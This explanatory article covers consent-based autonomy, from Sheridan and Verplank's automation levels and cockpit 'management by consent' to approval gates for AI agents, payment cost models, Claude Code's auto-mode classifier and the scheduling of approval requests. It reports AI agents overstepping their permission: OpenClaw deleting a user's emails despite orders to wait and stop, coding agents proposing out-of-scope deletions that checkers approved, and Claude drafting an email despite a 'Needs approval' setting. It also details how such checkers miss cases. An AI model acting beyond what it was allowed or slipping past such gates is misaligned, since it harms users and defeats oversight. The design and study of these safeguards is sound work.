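# Consent-based autonomy: machines that must get a person's approval before they act

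## What it means for a machine to act only by consent

In consent-based autonomy, which engineers also call management by consent, a machine proposes an action and cannot take it until a person explicitly approves. The usual counterpart is management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it. Researchers developed both ideas for airliner cockpits and later applied them to drones. Both now govern AI agents, programs that use a language model to send email, spend money or run code on a user's behalf.

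Suppose one operator is supervising four reconnaissance drones, and a newly discovered air-defence site lies across the route of one of them. The drone's planning software works out a detour that adds four minutes to the flight, but it cannot send the detour straight to the autopilot. Every proposed action must first pass through a gate, the part of the system that lets an action run, sends it to a person or blocks it. This gate has a rule that route changes need approval, so it holds the detour and shows the operator an approval request with the old route, the new one, the reason for the change and the delay. The operator, who is the approver here, checks that the detour stays out of closed airspace and approves it. The gate then passes the new waypoints to the autopilot, and the drone changes course.

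If the operator had refused the detour, the software would have had to look for another route. The defining feature of this arrangement is that the drone also would not have flown the detour if the operator had done nothing. Not taking the detour isn't automatically safe, because the old route still leads to the air-defence site. The designers therefore also have to decide what the drone does while it waits, such as circling where it is.

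Most of the flying in this example needed no approval. The autopilot kept the drone level and on course, and the operator checked on it occasionally. This division of labour is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe it as one or more people setting the initial conditions for a computer, monitoring it and adjusting it from time to time, while the computer continuously senses and corrects. For drones, Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, divide the work into nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in the air, the next navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and its sensors or weapons. A person who has to fly the aircraft has little attention left for the outer loops, so one operator can handle several drones only if the innermost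 loop is fully automatic.

A designer can require consent for one task and not for another. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) defined separate levels of autonomy for four of a drone operator's tasks: allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. Calling a whole drone "consent-based" is imprecise unless one also names the decisions that need consent.

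### Levels 4 to 7, and what happens when nobody answers

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people and computers might share control of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines for this work did not exist, so the two engineers proposed intermediate levels of automation that would provide some of the same benefit. Their scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Acting by consent and acting by exception are adjacent levels in the middle.

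| Level | What the computer does | If the person gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action, which the person may or may not carry out | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the suggested action if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |

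Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical to the operator, with the same computer, the same proposal and the same two buttons. They differ in what happens if the operator presses neither button, perhaps because they are busy with another drone or their radio link has failed. At level 5 the computer does not act, so the likely failure is that a useful action is left undone. At level 6 it goes ahead, and a missed message is more likely to let a bad action through.

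The two levels also leave different records. Every action at level 5 has a person's approval on record, whereas an action at level 6 may have only the absence of a veto, which looks the same in the log whether the operator agreed, was looking elsewhere or never saw the message.

The limited time at level 6 is the veto window. Cummings and Mitchell built one into a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones. In the most automated version, a coloured box appeared beside a drone's timeline up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing action, and the operator could use it to veto the action. Without a veto, the computer armed and fired by itself once the preset conditions were met.

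Most later authors quote a shortened version of the scale that changes level 6. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) goes back to the original three-page table, where the computer at level 6 informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The short version allows the person a restricted time to veto. Only the original wording gives any assurance that the person could use the veto. The paper also points out that the functions in the original table include approving an action but not stopping one, although level 6 depends on the person being able to do so.

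*Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council report on air traffic control, explains that automation at level 7 informs the operator, who cannot influence the decision. A message such as "route changed" may matter a great deal for what the operator does next, but it is not a request for approval.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of weapons and of AI often use two shorter terms, "in the loop" and "on the loop". In control engineering, a loop is a repeating cycle of measuring a system, acting on it and measuring again. A person is "in the loop" when the cycle cannot complete without that person's decision, as at level 5, and "on the loop" when the cycle runs by itself while the person watches and can interrupt it, as at level 6.

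The second term covers more than level 6. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the US Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which operators can override but which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from them. The definition does not require advance notice of each engagement. A supervisor who learns of an action only once it is under way may be able to cut it short but cannot prevent it. When a system is said to keep "a human on the loop", it is therefore useful to ask whether the warning comes before the action and how long before.

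### From the cockpit to the AI agent

Management by consent came out of NASA's work on airliner automation. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) arranged the possible roles of a pilot along a continuum from direct manual control to autonomous operation, with management by consent and management by exception towards the autonomous end. Under management by consent, the automation receives goals and works on its own, but it needs the pilot's consent before it starts each successive phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Billings gave the example of the Airbus A320, which would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. He knew of no earlier aircraft with such a feature.

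Under management by exception, in the same report, the automation can perform every action the mission requires and does so unless the pilot objects. The flight computers of the time already worked this way, flying an entire route as programmed until the crew gave them new goals, most often when air traffic control changed a clearance during descent. Later drone research used a stricter version with a timed veto before each action, which Billings did not ask for. In that research, Cummings and Mitchell equate management by consent with level 5 and management by exception with level 6, and experimenters compared the two directly.

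The main concern in the 1991 report was that pilots were becoming less involved in flying. An airliner could fly for hours with very little for the crew to do, and even capable, motivated pilots get tired or lose concentration. Requiring consent at each phase would keep them aware of what the automation was about to do and give them a chance to intervene. But Billings expected pilots to resent and find ways around any task that only checked whether they were still there, so a request for consent has to concern something that matters to the flight.

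Billings once suggested that even a yaw damper, which automatically steadies an aircraft's nose from side to side, works by consent in older aircraft because the pilots can switch it off. That reading would make nearly every machine with an off switch consent-based and erase the difference between consent and exception, so the stricter definition, which requires explicit approval before the action, is the useful one. In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) later linked many incidents and a few serious accidents to automation that was too complex or opaque, or that gave its operators inadequate feedback.

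The 1991 report also predicted that consent would matter more once "smart" systems began to advise on decisions or make them, as AI agents do. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that compared versions of an agent. One version, the simplest kind of consent-based agent, wrote messages but could not send them until the participant approved or edited them. A second sent messages automatically and asked for approval only when it detected potentially sensitive information. A third sent every message, and participants could only watch.

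The experimenters labelled the first version "no autonomy", although an agent that composes a message and sends it on approval fits level 5 of the older scale. Newer scales for AI agents differ similarly, so a buyer or regulator can learn very little from a level number alone about whether an agent will stop and ask. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), approval appears near both ends of a five-level scale. An agent at level 1 needs the user to invoke it or approve before it acts. At level 4, where the user's role is that of "approver", the agent works alone and asks only about consequential actions or when it runs into trouble. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has a middle level at which an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage, and only the first of these conditions is consent. The closest match to level 5 is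 level A2 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), where an agent may take a consequential action only after the required human approval or "equivalent external confirmation".

### An action, a plan or a class of actions

Part of the disagreement comes from how much a person approves at once. Sheridan and Verplank's title limited their table to decisions about "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied it to whole missions and teams, and point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is small enough.

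In the drone example, the operator approved a single action, one detour at one moment. The operator could instead have approved a plan, such as the afternoon's route past four sites in a fixed order, and the drone would then have flown each leg without asking again. Approving one of Billings's phases of flight falls between the two, since a descent consists of many small control actions that the pilot enables together. The operator could also have set a standing rule, which approves a class of actions in advance, such as any detour that adds less than five minutes and stays inside the assigned area.

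AI agents offer the same choice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes users approving an intention stated in ordinary language, such as booking travel for a conference, and administrators setting a policy on how much an agent may spend or which data it may read. The reason is that one person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, too many to approve one at a time.

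A person who approves a standing rule may never see the particular detour the drone takes under it. The drone is at level 7 if we classify it by that detour and it reports what it did, but at level 5 if we classify it by the rule, which had no force until a person agreed to it. Both descriptions are correct, so a vendor can choose the more flattering one. Any claim that a system acts only by consent therefore needs to state what the person consented to.

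*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which each consent is tied to a specific agent, action and goal, and to the norms the two parties have agreed on. If any of these changes, the old consent no longer applies and the agent needs a new one. The agreement can also include conditions, an expiry date and prohibitions. In the paper's example, a person lends a friend a car for a few days to move house, but forbids parking it in front of the old house. Under this model, an operator who approved a route past four sites has not approved a fifth, even if adding it seems sensible.

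Consent in the model also lasts until it expires or the giver openly withdraws it. If a parent agrees that a child may take the car and then goes to sleep, the child still has permission. A person can therefore approve a machine's action in advance, but may not be watching when the machine acts.

### What makes consent informed

Billings set a condition on consent: "it must be informed consent". A person approving a machine's action must therefore know what will happen, be able to refuse, and have time to judge. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, draws a longer list of criteria from law and philosophy, most of which fit under these three requirements.

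The approver knows what will happen only if their beliefs are true and complete on the points that matter. Singh adds that the party seeking consent must not mislead. A request is incomplete if it shows the detour accurately but omits that it will use up the fuel reserve.

A person may be unable to refuse a request even when there is a button for doing so. Singh's criteria include freedom from coercion, and his standard example of bad practice is the non-negotiable software licence that a user must accept before the program will open. Machines can create the same situation without anyone intending it. If the drone's request arrives when the old route is no longer flyable and the software has no other route to offer, the operator has no real choice but to approve it.

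Singh requires the person to be mentally fit to consent and to be paying attention. Paying attention takes time, though he does not list time as a separate requirement. When users get requests faster than they can read them, they start to approve by reflex, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls "consent fatigue".

The gate cannot check most of this, because it registers only that somebody pressed a button. For Apeiron and colleagues, that outward act changes the permissions even if the consent is insincere. For Singh, consent is valid only if the person is paying attention and has true beliefs. A working system has to use the first standard, since a computer can detect a click but cannot easily detect understanding. However, the approval has value as a safeguard only when it meets the second standard. Singh cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing,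 which is causing harm without the other person's real consent, and culpability, which is acting without even believing that one has it. By this distinction, a company whose agent sends a mistaken payment after someone reflexively clicks to approve it may have done wrong without being culpable.

In 1991 Billings wrote that designers needed more basic research on how to require consent without it "becoming perfunctory". Thirty-four years later, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of its approver level.

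## Deciding which actions need approval

One way to keep approvals from becoming meaningless is to ask for fewer of them. The gate can do this by running some actions and blocking others without asking. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices might open files without asking, need approval to make a payment, and be unable to change the company's bank details.

Asking for approval of a doubtful action prevents harm only if the approver notices that something is wrong. It also takes up the approver's time and sometimes stops a good action, so it is not always the safe choice.

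### When asking pays

Suppose the agent proposes to pay a supplier. Let p be the chance that the payment is wrong, L the loss if a wrong payment goes out, and B the benefit of a correct one. The approver refuses a share h of the wrong requests, which is the catch rate, and mistakenly refuses a share f of the good ones. Each request costs c, mostly in the approver's time. If blocking counts as zero, the three outputs have these expected values:

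| Output | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Run | (1 − p)·B − p·L |
| Ask | (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − h)·L − c |
| Block | 0 |

Where running beats blocking, asking is worthwhile if its value is higher than the value of running. Subtracting one line from the other gives the condition:

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average loss that the approver prevents per request. The right side is the cost of asking plus the value of good payments that the approver refuses.

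Suppose 2% of a company's automated payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses $1,000, and each correct one is worth $50. Letting every payment run without approval is worth an average of $29 per payment, so it is better than blocking them all. If each approval request costs $2 and the approver refuses 5% of good payments, asking costs $4.45 per payment, including $2.45 in lost good payments. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the approver catches more than about 22% of the wrong payments. An approver who catches half of them prevents an average of $10 in losses per request, but one who catches 13.6% prevents only $2.72, and the company would do better to let the payments run.

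The 13.6% figure comes from an experiment with paid testers that the AI company Anthropic describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so an approver this weak is realistic.

When a mistake would cause a large enough loss, blocking an action is better than running it without approval, so asking is worthwhile only if it is better than blocking. This is true when the expected benefit from correct actions that are approved, (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B, exceeds the expected loss from wrong actions that are approved, p·(1 − h)·L, plus the cost of asking, c. If a wrong payment lost $10,000 rather than $1,000, the approver would have to catch about 78% of wrong payments before asking was better than blocking. Approval is therefore a poor safeguard for the most dangerous actions unless the approver is very good at spotting errors. The formula also ignores the possibility that every extra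 request may leave the approver less attentive to the next.

### Two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to set up appointments. LookOut estimated from the text of a message the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then compared the expected utility of doing nothing, asking the user, and opening the calendar and filling in an appointment, and chose the option with the highest.

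On a graph of expected utility against that probability, each of the three options is a straight line. Asking is less annoying than making an unwanted appointment but slower than making a wanted one right away, so the line for asking is highest in the middle. It crosses the other two lines at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. Users could also set the thresholds themselves. Horvitz noted that the thresholds should change with circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one.

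The payment example also has two thresholds. With a catch rate of 50%, asking is the best option when the chance of a wrong payment is between about 0.9% and 8.3%. With a catch rate of 13.6%, that range shrinks to between 3.2% and 5.0%, and below a catch rate of about 9% it disappears. Horvitz assigned one utility to asking a user who wants the service and another to asking one who doesn't, which hides the effect of the user's own mistakes. Separating out h and f shows how much the case for asking depends on them.

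When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week and left the rest to them. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether to delete a message could move it to an archive folder instead. Archiving reduces L, perhaps by enough that the agent no longer needs approval.

### When to stop during a long task

Horvitz's calculation covers one decision at a time, but many agents carry out tasks with dozens of steps, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) model when such an agent should ask the user to confirm its progress. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only about 35% of the time. Checking every step is tedious, but a user who checks only at the end may have to search a long way back for the first mistake, and the agent then has to redo everything that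 followed it.

For each possible next checkpoint, the model adds the time the user needs to confirm the result to the expected time needed to fix an error. Fixing an error means looking through the steps since the last checkpoint, correcting the first wrong one and waiting while the agent repeats the rest. The model weights this time by the probability that each step is the first to fail. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one example, the five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best schedule has the user check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

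In a test of these schedules, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Nearly all of the time saved was on tasks where the error came early, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task slightly longer.

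This model accounts only for time, so an email to the wrong person counts for no more than a wrong click that takes equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that users recognise a wrong result whenever they check, but in the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

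A more basic difference from consent is that the user checks the agent's steps after it has carried them out. That works for a shopping cart, which the agent can refill, but a payment or a deletion needs the user's approval first.

### Lists, consequences and judgement

Designers seldom have numbers for p and L. The three main kinds of gate are different ways of approximating them.

The simplest way to decide which actions need approval is to use a fixed list. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several such lists for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In Manual mode, the agent can read files without approval but needs it for most edits, commands and network connections. In a mode for locked-down scripts, only tools on a pre-approved list can run. A few actions, such as deleting certain critical folders, never get automatic approval, even in the mode that otherwise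 skips all checks.

Lists are predictable, and anyone can read them to find out what the gate will do. But they match the form of a command, regardless of its effect. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule requiring approval for "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, does not match the same command with a folder name inserted between the two words. A list also gives little indication of the stakes when one tool can do many things, such as the command line, which can display a folder or erase it.

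A second kind of gate uses rules about consequences, such as requiring the agent to ask before it spends money and forbidding it to delete anything. These rules approximate L more closely. Reversibility matters because an action that is easy to undo has a limited L, however often it is wrong. These rules are difficult to apply because the gate has to work out which consequences each tool can have.

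Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied a third kind, in which a language model judges each proposed action against the user's request. This kind can account for both p and L, because the model considers both whether the user wanted the action and what the action would do. It is also the hardest kind to predict. But first we look at how well a model does the narrower job of recognising consequences.

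Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a gate of the second kind and tested it on 120 tools. A language model read each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and labelled what the tool could do, such as delete, send or spend. Three people had labelled the same tools independently. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model's main label agreed with the human one 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched 69% of the time. Across all 120 tools, the model's full set matched 72.5% of the time, compared with 43% for a search for words like "delete".

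Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The gate missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the approver lowered the misses to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This did not help more because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

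Yan chose many ambiguous and high-stakes tools on purpose, so the error rates for a typical set of tools may be lower. But none of the tools had a deliberately misleading description, as a malicious one might. The gate also labels tools rather than individual calls, so deleting a spam message and deleting a signed contract get the same label. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. Even with perfect labels, a series of permitted steps can still add up to harm, and a rule set to "ask", which most people in Yan's separate user study preferred, still leaves the decision to the approver.

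### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode combines all three kinds of gate. A second model, the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. Since August 2026 auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the company's documentation together give this sequence:

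1. The user's explicit "deny" and "ask" rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, and an ask rule always brings up a request for approval.
2. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow "allow" rule. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one for any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
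3. Edits to files inside the project folder run without review, since the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it sees no problem, the action runs.
5. If the quick verdict is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
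6. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a screen where it could ask anyone, it shuts down.

Some rules in the classifier's instructions are absolute. One forbids sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, even if the user directly requests it. Other rules have listed exceptions or can be overridden by a specific request. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does.

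The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the tool output because that output may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

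Auto mode runs or blocks most actions without asking the user. Under the formula, this is the better choice when approvers catch few errors. But most of these actions are not consent-based in the sense used here, because a classifier clears them instead of a person. At most, the user has accepted a class of actions by choosing the mode or leaving the default in place.

The classifier's error rate depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's first evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by company staff and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick verdict alone would have missed 6.6% of those cases, but it would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as covered by the user's words.

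Yang and colleagues found much higher miss rates when they tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents' automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's as well, and the checker approved it.

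Most of these misses were due more to incomplete requests than to the checkers. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule they broke was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Stronger models did not reliably help. One seemed to, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so it also stopped many legitimate actions.

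Adding a sentence that stated the limits, such as "only files owned by alex", helped far more. The checkers then missed 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer good ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so this is close to the best possible result, and few users would state their limits so completely. Still, it suggests that a clear request can help more than a better gate, because it lowers p before any action reaches the gate.

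### Why the gate has to be outside the agent

All of these gates are separate from the agent whose actions they check. A user can instead tell an agent to ask first, but that can fail. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her email anyway.

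The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its context, shortening the earlier conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. The instruction was lost in the process. Yue told the agent several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to end it. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

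This could happen without the agent defying the instruction, because the requirement to ask existed only as a sentence in its context. Once that sentence was gone, nothing else prevented the agent from acting on the inbox without approval. Her messages telling it to stop had the same weakness, since they also depended on the agent reading and obeying them.

A gate outside the agent would have held each deletion until Yue approved it, whatever the agent remembered. Yan's gate, for example, sits between the agent and its tools and applies the user's rules to each call before passing it on. But the rules would still have had to cover the way OpenClaw was deleting the messages. It was using typed commands, so a list that required approval only for an email program's delete button would have missed those deletions.

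The agent must also be unable to change its own approval rules. Claude Code ignores chat requests to switch permission modes. It also does not accept auto-mode rules from settings files in the project folder, because anyone who contributed to the project could add rules that let more actions run without approval.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines 21 mostly academic proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, as well as five commercial agents. Its classification of enforcement methods starts with no enforcement, where the system relies on the agent to comply, as Yue did. Twelve of the proposals enforce their rules through fixed program code or by asking the user, without relying on a language model's judgement. In twelve, setting rules takes little effort, and eleven express the rules in a formally defined language. None of the 21 does all three,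 and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Only three of the 21 proposals rely on the user to decide during a task. When the two researchers tried the five commercial agents in May and June 2026, four relied on the user at least some of the time. Otherwise, the commercial products usually had a model review actions, with little explanation or control for the user. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser, and it opened Gmail there although the ordinary chat version needed permission to do so.

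Michael and Roesner watched the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The browser's technical log marked the action as not requiring approval, and when they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to stop this behaviour was to withdraw the chatbot's access to the email tool.

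## Filtering and ranking requests for the approver

A gate may send one person several actions to approve within a few minutes. The system that presents these requests ranks them, combines some of them, and sets how much supporting information to include with each. If it does this poorly, an urgent action can wait behind a trivial one, or the approver can miss a fact that would have led them to refuse.

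### Which request to show first

Suppose three requests are waiting. For each one, every minute without an answer does some harm, such as wasting a drone's fuel or delaying a shipment, and the review takes a certain time.

| Request | Cost of delay per minute | Minutes needed | Cost divided by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The approver can reduce the total loss from delay by dividing each request's loss per minute by the minutes needed to answer it, then handling the request with the highest result first. This gives the order B, C, A and a total loss of 1 + 4.5 + 27 = 32.5. Ranking by loss per minute alone gives the order A, C, B. The approver then answers A after 3 minutes, C after 4 and B after 4.5, for a total loss of 18 + 12 + 9 = 39. With the first rule, A waits a minute and a half longer, but B and C no longer have to wait while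 the approver works through A.

W. E. Smith published this rule in 1956. Lawler, Lenstra, Shmoys and colleagues (2020) prove it in *Elements of Scheduling* by swapping neighbouring requests. If C comes right after A, moving C ahead shortens its wait by three minutes, which reduces the total weighted delay by 9, and lengthens A's wait by one minute, which adds 6. The swap doesn't affect any other request. Any order that breaks the rule contains a pair of neighbours like this, so it cannot have the lowest total weighted delay.

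A real system has to estimate how long each review will take. *Scheduling Jobs with Stochastic Holding Costs* (2021) notes that the order is still the best on average when review times are random, provided the system knows the average time for each request. In *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, Ayalon and Cohen (2026) worked out how much bad estimates can raise the total cost. If reviews take between half and twice as long as expected, the estimates are off by a combined factor of four, and the total cost is at most the square root of four, or two, times that of the best possible order.

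Their proof assumes that the harm from delaying each request is known, but in an approval queue this is probably harder to estimate than the review time. An agent's developer also has a reason to exaggerate it, because a request marked urgent gets an answer sooner. If most requests carry the top priority, the ranking is useless. Industrial control rooms guard against this by setting targets for the share of alarms at each priority. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives typical targets of about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

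### When requests expire

Smith's rule assumes that the harm from waiting grows steadily and that every request eventually gets an answer. Many requests have a deadline instead. For example, approval for a drone's detour is useless once the drone has passed the turning point.

If request A expires after four minutes, the order B, C, A no longer works, because the approver finishes A half a minute too late. Of the orders that meet the deadline, B, A, C has the lowest cost, 35.5.

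When every request has a deadline, the system can sort them by deadline. Lawler and colleagues show that if any order meets all the deadlines, this one does, and sorting this way doesn't require knowing how long each review takes. But it can fail badly when the approver can't finish every request in time. Suppose three requests need two minutes each and expire after one, three and five minutes. Taken in that order, the approver finishes them after two, four and six minutes and misses every deadline. The approver could have answered the last two in time by skipping the first, which was impossible to finish before it expired.

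A system that ranks requests by the current penalty for delay can leave those with deadlines waiting until they are late. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule*, study jobs that have no delay penalty before their deadline and a large one afterwards. The usual extension of Smith's rule gives these jobs priority only once they are late. Li and colleagues instead rank each job by its expected penalty a little later, and look further ahead when the system is busier. In their simulations, this outperformed all the existing methods they tested.

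Their jobs stay in the queue after the deadline, whereas an expired request may be lost permanently. *Near-Optimal Adaptive Policies for Serving Stochastically Departing Customers* (2022) explains that ranking each customer by a simple index is no longer optimal once customers can leave unserved. The paper aims to maximize the total value of the customers served before they leave.

Favouring quick requests can also mean that slow ones never get an answer. *On the SRPT Scheduling Discipline in Many-Server Queues with Impatient Customers* (2021) analyses large, overloaded service systems that always take the shortest job first. Customers with short jobs are served immediately, while those with long jobs wait until they give up. The result is for systems with many servers, so it would be less clear-cut with a single approver. Still, the requests that take longest to review may be the complicated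 ones that most need a person's judgement. If the system proceeds when it gets no answer, these requests are also the most likely to go ahead without review.

### When to interrupt

The approver gains nothing by interrupting one review to do another if all the requests are there from the start, but can gain by switching when new ones arrive. Suppose the approver has two minutes of request A left when a new request arrives that takes one minute to review and loses 4 units of value for each minute it waits. A loses 6 units a minute, which divided by the two minutes left gives it a score of 3. The new request scores 4, so it should go first. Switching spares the new request two minutes of waiting, which saves 8 units, and delays A by one minute, which loses 6, for a net gain of 2.

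This calculation assumes that the approver can return to A where they left it. If they need more than 20 seconds to find their place again, the gain disappears. A new request therefore has to be considerably more urgent than the current one to justify an interruption, and other requests can wait until the approver finishes. Designers can also make it easier to resume an interrupted request. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), describes a text list of past events that a drone operator can consult after an interruption.

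A request can also come before the approver is able to judge it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that prompted doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. The alert appeared if a doctor opened this process before pharmacists had finished their part of it. An AI agent makes the same mistake if it asks for permission to release software while the tests are still running.

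### Why most warnings can be false

Better ordering doesn't reduce the number of requests. To do that, a system can screen actions and send the approver only those that look harmful. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter flags 95% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag these:

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
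| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged actions are harmful, so the approver sees about 53 false alarms for every real one. Harmless actions are so common that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely help, because even if the filter caught all of them, just under 2% of the actions it flagged would be harmful. To raise that share to half, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless action in 1,000 instead of one in 20. The designer could also use the filter only on riskier kinds of action. Where one action in 20 is harmful, half of the actions the same filter flags are harmful.

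Despite its many false alarms, the filter spares the approver about 95% of the reviews, and a flagged action is nearly 19 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. As the payment example showed, asking for approval can be worthwhile even when few requests are wrong, if the approver catches enough of the wrong ones. But an approver who has just seen 50 false alarms has good reason to expect another, and may stop looking closely. The filter also misses five harmful actions, which run without approval if the system lets unflagged actions through.

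### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospital software that warns doctors about their prescriptions provides a lot of evidence on how people respond to frequent warnings. The roles are the reverse of those in consent-based autonomy. The doctor proposes an action and the software flags it, so overriding a warning is not the same as carelessly approving a request. In both cases, though, a person has to decide whether each message deserves attention.

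*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research showing that clinicians across health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. The same review describes a large academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant. The hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%. If that cut removed only insignificant alerts, about two-thirds of the remaining ones would still have been insignificant.

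Clinicians may override an alert because they know of an exception or have already seen the same warning, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the real ones. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't prove carelessness, and a hospital has to check whether the overrides were justified.

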